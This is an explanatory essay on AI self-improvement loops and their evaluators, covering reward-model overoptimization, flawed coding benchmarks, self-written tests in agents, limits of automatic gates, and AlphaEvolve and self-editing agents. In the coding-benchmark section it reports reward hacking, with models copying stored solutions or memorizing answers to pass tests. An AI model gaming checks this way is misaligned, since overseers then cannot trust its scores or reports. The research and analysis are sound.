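
An imperfect check can still measure the average quality of a batch of answers accurately, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Using the same check to pick the best answer is riskier. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point. Across 1,000 answers, the errors nearly cancel out in the average. But the highest score will typically be about 4.6 points above average, and half of that will be error, because picking the highest score favors answers whose errors raised their scores.

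Random errors like these make the winner worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Optimization does more damage when a check relies on a feature that accompanies quality only in familiar cases. For example, if the longer answers in a judge's training data were usually better, the judge may learn to reward length. Training a model to raise the judge's score can then make its answers so long that they get worse even as the score rises.

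### Where true quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model that scores each answer. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score as the measure of true quality.

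The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, the distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of 1.2, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 2.4.

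The gold score first rose and then fell. The table gives the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gain, and the peak of each curve, found by setting its slope to zero. α reflects the benefit of optimizing, and β reflects how strongly the proxy misleads as the distance grows. Each method has its own α and β.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true quality | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
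| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Quality then peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and the gain there is 1. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives a higher proxy score but a true gain of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000, and the predictions held up well.

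Larger proxies had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimization. A larger language model started with better answers but gained less from the same proxy, and its quality peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller model's. Song and colleagues likewise found that a fixed checker helps stronger models less.

Periodically replacing the proxy should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal stages, and training a new proxy on fresh labels for each, would raise the total gain by βd ln k, so ten stages would add 2.3βd. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Each stage also requires new labels, which are expensive if they come from people.

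These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They also leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. But the basic curve has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

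Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of data behind the judge. If a judge learns from M comparisons and K is the KL divergence (d² in the notation above), they show that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

With little optimization, K limits how good the answers can be, which explains the early rise in the curves. Once K exceeds about log M, the limit comes from the judge's data instead, and further optimization risks making the answers worse.

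They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. If the gain follows √log M exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons, because log M has to quadruple.

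This limit assumes that researchers choose the comparisons before they know which answers are good. A loop that keeps collecting comparisons of its newest answers might do better, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work. They also have not tested the law with human preferences or by training a model against the judge.

### Faults in coding tests

Tests that check code can be flawed too, even though they are generally considered more reliable than learned judges. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding models, asks a model to fix a real problem in an existing program and runs tests on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82.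 In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and could reject working solutions because of implementation details.

The 138 audited problems were not a random sample. They made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and enough of them were flawed that at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. That is still a lot for a benchmark that developers used to compare models whose scores differed by a few points. The problems had also been through an earlier round of human checking, which the benchmark's name refers to.

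OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests required a class to have the exact name the original programmer gave it, even though the task did not mention that name.

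These tests err mostly by rejecting good work, which can reward the wrong skill. Being a better programmer does not help a model work out a name the task never states, but remembering the original solution does. If 30% of tasks were impossible to solve honestly, an honest model could score at most 70%, and a loop that kept whatever scored higher would start to favor memorization. Some models passed even more easily by copying solutions from the projects' stored histories of changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

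Copying the answer is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking can obscure how much a model has improved. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Anyone using that estimate to judge whether AI progress is speeding up would first have to choose a scoring rule.

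### Agents that write their own tests

People wrote the tests in those benchmarks, but a self-improving agent may have to write its own tests because people can't write new ones after every change. Veritas had models write verifiers for other agents' work, but an agent that tests itself can change both the work and the standard for judging it.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five Atari games. Each model received a weak game-playing program and some tests. In each of ten rounds, it could rewrite both, and the tests then gave the program a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also ran the program under slightly different conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action, but never showed the model those results.

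All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score on every game.

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 272 | 1,669 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 | 42,055 |
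| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 879 | 6,952 |

If a model is wrong about how a game works, the same error can end up in both its program and its tests, and the program then passes. Nothing suggests that the models were trying to cheat. Some never found a good strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it while their self-scores stayed high. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a Breakout program that scored 17.6, replaced it with one that scored 7.5, got back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, with nearly all its tests passing throughout.

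Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to destroy good strategies, while stronger models are more stable but still misjudge how their programs will do in the hidden evaluation. Their figures support the second part of this conclusion better than the first. In a Breakout comparison that gave each model the same number of attempts, GPT-5.5 lost an average of 9.5 points between its best program and its last, from a peak of about 17. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 2.3 points from a peak of about 3.6. Both lost more than half of their gains, so greater ability did not reliably protect those gains.

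Stricter rules for the model's own tests did not help much. In Breakout, four of the six models did worse when they could strengthen their tests but not weaken them, and four did worse when each new program had to beat a trivial program. A model can make its tests harder without making them more like the hidden evaluation.

Guo and colleagues then added an outside audit called SEAL. It runs the new program and the current one on a fixed set of hidden games and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The model is told only whether the audit accepted its program. Adding the audit raised the final Breakout score for all six models; Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers also revealed the audit's scores to the models, results worsened for five of the six and improved for none.

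Some of the audit's benefit comes from keeping the old version when a new one fails. With equal numbers of attempts, the average final score in Breakout was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the models' own tests decided whether to return to the previous version, and 15.4 with the audit. The case for an outside check is therefore weaker in this comparison than in the main results, where the models' own tests often made that decision poorly. Each average covers only a few runs.

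The audit can be wrong too. In one long run, it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 programs because they scored lower on the audit than that program.

The reason more careful self-testing may not be enough is partly statistical. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that a good change and a bad change would produce any given observation available to the agent. Guo and colleagues show that, for any rule based on that evidence,

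false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

Suppose good and bad changes look almost the same in the evidence available to the agent, with a total variation distance D of 0.1. Then the rate at which the agent accepts bad changes and the rate at which it rejects good ones add up to at least 90%. Weighing the same evidence differently cannot make both rates small, so the agent needs new evidence.

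A fixed outside test also stops being useful once all the candidates pass, because it can no longer rank them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues saw searches stall for this reason and built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. An evaluator stays fixed during each stage of the search. At the end of a stage, a new evaluator replaces it only if the new one is more accurate on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. When that happens, the system deletes the old evaluator's scores.

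Iacob and colleagues used this, for example, to correct a bias in AI reviewers of research papers, which had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. The system rewarded new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old ones had let through, while still requiring accuracy on the real examples. Those examples keep the standard from drifting, but an evaluator can improve only in ways that they reveal. The searches so far have been short, and Iacob and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains grow over longer ones.

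### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better tests reduce these failures, but the theorem by Moser and colleagues rules out an automatic gate that accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. It rests on four main assumptions:

- The gate always reaches a verdict.
- Quality depends on what a program does, whatever its code looks like.
- At least one possible program is better than another.
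- A candidate can be any program, including one whose output depends on the gate's verdict.

A gate can easily guarantee that it never accepts a bad change by rejecting every change, or that it never misses a good one by accepting every change. Requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, is a more useful way to avoid bad changes, but any gate that requires one misses infinitely many real improvements.

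The problem remains even if a program only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that no program can always do this without sometimes returning a non-improvement, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Hiding the gate from the agent makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program with a fixed rule.

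Time limits on the tests restore the guarantees for a finite list of proposals. To do the opposite of what the gate's verdict implies, a candidate must first run the gate. The gate tests each candidate for up to the full time limit, so running it takes longer than the limit allows, and the candidate times out and fails.

These guarantees cover only the timed score, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises while true quality falls. Suppose the first program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to pass any of the timed tests. Each update makes one solution fast enough to pass and breaks another. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly accepted each update under its rule, because the timed score rose every time. Occasionally repeating the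 tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

The theorem would hold even if a gate failed on only one contrived program, so it gives no estimate of how often real gates fail. It does not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for a restricted kind of change. Real updates also need not follow the constructed series of slow and fast programs. The benchmark audits and the Atari experiments are better evidence of how common failures are, although they cover only a few kinds of task.

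### Finding more solutions or accepting new ones

A real increase in a score can mean that the system finds acceptable solutions more often, or that it can now accept solutions to tasks for which it could accept none before. Lu (2026) draws this distinction in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. The pass@k experiments tested a similar distinction in what a model can produce, while Lu's concerns the rules around the model, including what it may change and what the check will accept.

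Lu illustrates the difference with small programs that take eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Seven gates combine the inputs in pairs, like a knockout tournament. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR, and all start as AND. The task is to change the gates until the program's output matches a target for every possible input. An agent allowed to change all seven gates can match 3⁷ = 2,187 different targets.

An agent that tried the programs in a random order needed 1,094 checks on average to find the right one. A second agent, which received an example of an error after each failed check and skipped any program the examples ruled out, needed only about ten. Better feedback made the search faster, but both agents could solve the same 2,187 tasks. The feedback reduced total computing by less than it reduced checks, because the second agent still had to examine the programs it skipped.

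Permissions do change which targets the agent can reach. If it may edit only the four gates that read the inputs directly, it can reach just 81 targets. However well it searches, it can't build a program that outputs 1 only when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. That target requires OR at the final gate, which the old rules fix as AND. With AND there, the gates for the last four inputs would have to output 1 whatever those inputs were, because the program must output 1 whenever the first four are all 1. The same argument applies to the gates for the first four, so the program would always output 1.

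Wider permissions also make the search harder. Trying programs in random order took 41 checks on average when only four gates could be edited, compared with 1,094 when all seven could. An agent with a small budget could therefore solve a smaller share of its tasks after its permissions were widened, even though it could solve more of them in principle.

Lu's agents were simple search procedures rather than language models, and their verifier checked every possible input, which is impossible for most software. The results don't set a limit on how fast a real system can improve, but they show why a benchmark score alone cannot establish that a self-improvement loop has gained new capabilities. If the rules stay the same, better search eventually finds everything they allow. To go further, the agent needs a change in what it may do or in what the check accepts. If the agent makes that change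 itself, someone has to confirm that the new check still accepts only correct work.

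## Evolutionary search driven by an automatic evaluator

An evolutionary search maintains a pool of programs, has a language model rewrite some of them, and keeps those that score well. As in Lu's experiments, people decide what the search may change and how it scores the results. Lu's agents had at most 2,187 programs to choose from, but an evolutionary search has an unlimited number, so it has to build on partial successes.

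Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, has slightly reduced the cost of training Google's own models. Its published figures allow a rough estimate of how much one round of improvement helps the next.

### One problem, step by step

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, to the cap set problem. Each point is a list of n numbers, all 0, 1 or 2, and sums wrap around so that 3 counts as 0. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three add up to zero in every position. For n = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (0,2) would make it no longer a cap set, because (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,3), which counts as (0,0).

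The aim is to find the largest cap set. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. But a cap set is easy to check, because for any two points, only one third point would make the three sum to zero. A computer can therefore verify a set of 512 points with 130,816 lookups.

FunSearch does not look for the points directly. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not break the rule. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities. The search works as follows:

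1. People supply a seed program and an evaluator. Here the seed gives every point the same priority, and the evaluator returns the size of the finished cap set.
2. FunSearch copies the seed into several separate pools, called islands.
3. It picks an island at random and chooses two parent programs from it, favoring high scores and short code.
4. It shows the language model both parents, the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version.
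5. It runs the new program and scores the result. It discards programs that take too long or produce an invalid set.
6. It adds every valid program to the parents' island, even one that scores worse than its parents, and returns to step 3.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This lets the search continue from another island if all the programs on one share a poor approach.

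To choose parents, FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores. The chance of choosing group i, with score sᵢ, is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose an island has two groups, with scores of 500 and 490. The better group supplies 73% of the parents if T is 10, and more than 99% if T is 2. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between trying varied parents and concentrating on the best ones.

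For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. The searches took on the order of a million programs, which was practical because the checks ran on ordinary processors, typically ten for each copy of the language model.

People also helped between searches by narrowing the next ones, which the evaluator could not do because it only scored solutions. On a related problem, about how fast the largest cap sets grow with n, FunSearch raised the best known lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the next searches to symmetric solutions. These searches raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

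### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept the basic cycle but used stronger language models and gave them more information, including the results of earlier programs.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs it needs | Millions | Thousands |
| Time for one check | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
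| Do larger language models help? | No | Yes |

Making fewer attempts leaves more computing time to check each one. A million 20-minute checks take about 333,000 hours of computing. The same total would allow about 3,300 checks of 100 hours each, which is roughly what Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but it shows how better proposals can partly make up for slower checks.

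AlphaEvolve also saves computation by testing each program on easy cases first and moving to harder ones only if the results are promising. In experiments on matrix multiplication, the search did worse without the pool of earlier programs, without background information in the prompt, with only a small language model, or when it could rewrite only one function.

The 48-multiplication method for four-by-four matrices came from this search. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for such methods, and the evaluator ran it from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications in any method it found. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest multiple of one half to make the method exact. Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 of the matrix sizes they tried. For three-by-three matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known method with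 23 multiplications.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of these experiments took only hours to set up. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, the experts spent many months on other problems discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

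Other developers have reproduced the approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore does not depend on Google's models, but it still needs a problem that a program can score.

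### Results that fed back into AI development

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the chips, code and data centers it uses to build AI. These are the main results from 2025, all reported by Google.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel (low-level routine) that multiplies matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% | Timing on real chips, with half the input sizes kept for testing |
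| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of all Google's computing | Simulation, then unseen recent workloads, then measurement in use |
| A kernel for attention, a core step in language models | 32% faster in one setup | Random inputs, then proof by human experts that it works for all inputs |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Less unnecessary circuitry | Formal checks and review by chip designers |

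The scheduling result builds directly on FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues used to evolve rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On one simulated set of 100,000 items, a standard rule used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. Assigning jobs to machines is a similar problem, in which each job needs both processing power and memory.

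The circuit result was less impressive, since other design software found the same saving independently. But according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using the system to design its next AI chips by May 2026. The company also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, work that had previously taken people months. The report does not give enough detail to estimate how much these newer results speed up AI development.

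### How much one round speeds the next

Based on the 2025 figures, if Google put both the training and the data-center savings into AI research, the next round would have about 1.7% more computing than the last. Cutting training time by 1% lets the same chips do 1 / 0.99 = 1.010 times as much training, and recovering 0.7% of computing multiplies this by about 1.007. This estimate is generous, because Google's data centers also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

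In the simple model used earlier, a round's gain is proportional to its budget and to the average gain per proposal. The feedback factor is therefore

g = 1.017 × (next round's gain per proposal) / (this round's gain per proposal)

For g to stay at one or above, the gain per proposal must fall by no more than about 1.7% from round to round.

This is unlikely if the search keeps working on the same target, as the kernel example shows. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total. A second 23% speedup would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel would by then account for less of the total. Even if that speedup were just as easy to find, and the search had 1.7% more compute, g would be about 0.84. Further rounds on this kernel could never save more than about 5% of the original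 training time.

Google could instead use the saved computing to train a better model to write the proposals. But if ability grows with the logarithm of computing, as playing strength did in Hex, 1.7% more computing would bring less than a hundredth of the benefit of a tenfold increase.

If AlphaEvolve found new savings of 1.7% in every round, it would take 41 rounds for the same chips to do twice as much work. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that each cycle of improving AlphaEvolve itself takes months. At two rounds a year, doubling would take about 20 years, and almost all of the progress would come from finding new savings rather than from the extra computing that earlier savings provided.

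Saving engineers' time could matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing the kernel took days instead of several months, although Google DeepMind says it previously took weeks. But if kernel optimization accounted for a tenth of the time between one model and the next, completing it instantly would make the whole cycle only 11% faster.

Some training code has more room for improvement than Gemini's, where Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy savings. Karpathy's 2026 autoresearch project, which uses a single error score to evaluate changes to one training script, cut training time by 11%, or about 0.6% per successful change, so the same chips can do 12% more training. Google DeepMind reports that the financial company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

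Autoresearch also does not improve the agent that proposes the changes. The agent runs on one language model and edits the code that trains another, much smaller one. After 700 experiments, the small model trains faster, but the agent's own model is unchanged. The agent can learn from the results it reads, but the faster training code does not make it a better researcher.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

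A coding agent can use some of its gains to improve itself further by editing its harness, the scaffold of instructions and tools around its language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It uses a score on a programming benchmark in place of the Gödel machine's proof that a change is beneficial.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses an agent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. To save money, the system first gives each new agent ten tasks and tests it further only if it does well.

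After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose flaws OpenAI later documented, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a step for reviewing their own solutions.

Choosing the best of 80 agents inflates the winning score, but not by enough to explain these results. If every agent still had a true success rate of 20% and attempted 200 tasks, the highest score would typically be about 27%.

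Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents never helped produce the next ones. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison is evidence that better agents made better changes, much as Tan and colleagues found with their revised improver, but it does not show that each round's gain was larger than the last. The second suggests that a system like autoresearch, which builds only on its best version so far, may miss changes that become useful later.

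The experiment assumes that an agent that is better at the benchmark is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, since both tasks involve editing code, but a good programmer may still choose poor features to add. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this problem with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure includes what an agent's descendants produce as well as the agent's own score. This is closer to what recursive improvement requires, but it takes longer to measure because the descendants must be created before they can be tested.

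### A test on unseen tasks

A system that repeatedly edits itself against one benchmark may learn that benchmark's quirks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models improve an agent's harness when the final tasks are hidden. The model being tested, called the optimizer, receives a simple agent and two sets of tasks. It sees detailed results on the first set but only an overall score on the second, and it can run the equivalent of four complete passes through each. It then submits one version of the agent, which the researchers score on a third, hidden set. The optimizer cannot change the agent's language model, the tasks or the scoring.

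All five optimizers used the same coding software. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each one achieved on the hidden tasks. For example, the agent for OfficeQA, which answers questions from documents, started at 34%, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 63% of the remaining 66 points, raising the agent's score to about 76%.

| Optimizer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus (research) | Terminal-Bench (command line) | GAIA (general tasks) |
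|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 48% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 2% | 4% | 17% |

Differences smaller than about four to seven points, depending on the task, are within measurement noise. The GAIA results also come from a different kind of test, because the starting agent there did not work at all.

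Most submitted agents scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score from the optimizer's search. The optimizers may have fitted their changes to the visible tasks, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. But many of the gains were real, even though the optimizers had only a few noisy checks.

Ursekar and colleagues argue that a system can succeed by trying many candidates when checking each one takes few resources, but must reason about what went wrong when checking takes many. Their results support this in part. Optimizers that tried changing more parts of the harness tended to do better, but those that spent more of their time reading the results tended to do worse.

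The choice of language model mattered more than the optimizer's own software. Changing the model altered the result by 14 points on average, and switching between the shared coding software and the developer's own altered it by 8. This suggests that agents may be limited if they can rewrite their code but cannot change their model, though it doesn't directly measure what they could gain, because both kinds of software were already well developed. The benchmark also covers only one round, in which the optimizer improves a different agent, so it doesn't test whether the gains compound.

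### Where the limits come from

When a search like this stops finding better solutions, the cause may be the evaluator, the language model, the resources needed for testing or the objective, and each has a different remedy.

A fixed evaluator limits what counts as progress. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and distinguish it from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes its own criteria. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind. A search scored on the size of cap sets can find larger ones but cannot move to a more important problem. Changing the evaluator removes this limit but brings back the risk that the new one accepts bad work.

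With a fixed language model, some good proposals may be too rare to find. Replacing the model alone can help. On OfficeQA, Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive GPT models as optimizers, and the share of possible improvement achieved rose with each model, from 3% to 49%. Five Claude Opus models ranged from 37% to 59%, with less steady progress. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next language model on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, which would let the search improve the model that generates its proposals.

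Tests that need a lot of computing limit how many proposals a system can try. Running tests in parallel saves time, but some improvements have to come one after another. The matrix-multiplication program needed 15 successive changes. If each test took 100 hours on one machine, testing 15 changes in sequence would take about two months. Spreading each test over 100 machines could reduce this to 15 hours, but it would not reduce the total computing. A test that requires training a full-sized model needs far more computing than this.

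Returns can still diminish after all of these improvements. Even with a perfect evaluator, an excellent language model and free tests, speeding up that one kernel would save no more than about 5% of Gemini's training time.

Working on many objectives at once can overcome this last limit, at least for a time. This is more than a theoretical possibility, since AlphaEvolve's use has spread from one kernel to chips, storage and compilers. If every part of Gemini's training ran 23% faster, the same budget would buy 23% more training, and the next round's gain per proposal could fall by almost 19% before g dropped below one. Better language models could slow or reverse that fall.

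Each new objective needs its own evaluator, however. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service, supplying the language models, the pool of programs and the method of choosing parents. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the evaluator, and designing it takes judgment about what matters. For one customer that wanted better sales forecasts, someone had to decide which errors were worst before the search could run automatically. The score combined accuracy over seven days and over 28 days, with a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, since these could leave the customer short of stock. Google Cloud reports an improvement of more than 5% after 200 rounds.

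## AI research tasks that can be scored automatically

Writing kernels and scheduling rules is a small part of AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. They note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so a high score is weak evidence of ability at the other tasks. How much a self-improvement loop can rely on automatic checks depends on how many of these tasks a program can score, and on whether the scores predict how well the finished model performs.

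### Three questions

Three questions help to sort the tasks:

1. Do researchers agree on a measure of success?
2. How much time and computing does one measurement take?
3. Does the measure predict what matters in the final model?

A task is cheap and objective to score if researchers agree on the measure and a result obtained in minutes or hours holds up in the final model. If they agree on the measure but only a large training run gives a trustworthy answer, scoring is objective but expensive. If they disagree about the measure, scoring depends on judgment.

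The table sorts twelve common tasks this way. The costs are approximate, and those for the last group are little more than guesses.

| Group | Task | Check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and objective | Tuning a kernel | Time it on the chip and compare its output with the original's | Seconds to minutes |
| | Debugging | Rerun the failing job and the tests | Minutes to hours |
| | Balancing work across machines | Run a simulator on recorded workloads | Minutes, under a dollar |
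| | Setting a small model's hyperparameters, such as the size of each training update | Error on held-out text after training | Minutes on eight GPUs, repeated to reduce noise |
| | Reproducing a paper | Rerun its code and compare the results | Up to the cost of the original experiments |
| Objective but expensive | Choosing a data mixture | Error and benchmark scores after training on it | Hours for a small model, up to millions of dollars for a large one |
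| | Changing the architecture | Error for a given amount of computing, at full size | Up to millions of dollars |
| | Speeding up a full-scale training run | Speed and error on the full cluster | Time on thousands of chips |
| Dependent on judgment | Designing a reward | Train on it, then look for reward hacking | A training run and expert review |
| | Designing an evaluation | Experts audit it and compare scores with real use | Weeks of expert time |
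| | Interpreting results | Other researchers re-examine them and run follow-up experiments | Days to months |
| | Choosing a direction | See whether the work pays off | Months to years |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives two examples of progress in the first group. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally take two or three days. The second example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

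Even when a task can be scored automatically, work that passes the check may not be good enough to use. For example, a software repair can work but be too messy for anyone to build on. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench Verified would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that pass its tests.

Which tasks can be scored automatically also depends on the models available. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the objection that a task may look unverifiable partly because current models are bad at it. Proofs in ordinary language became easier to score automatically when DeepSeek trained a good enough grader.

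### Making training code faster

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

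Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real training speedup, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Here, 98% of the original running time was avoidable, far more than AlphaEvolve could save in Google's well-tuned training kernel. The comparison between Claude models is more informative, since they all had the same task. Anthropic also calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, but its human figure covers at most one working day, and it does not report how much time or computing Claude used.

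The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because many people have already worked on the code. Contestants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed error on held-out text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

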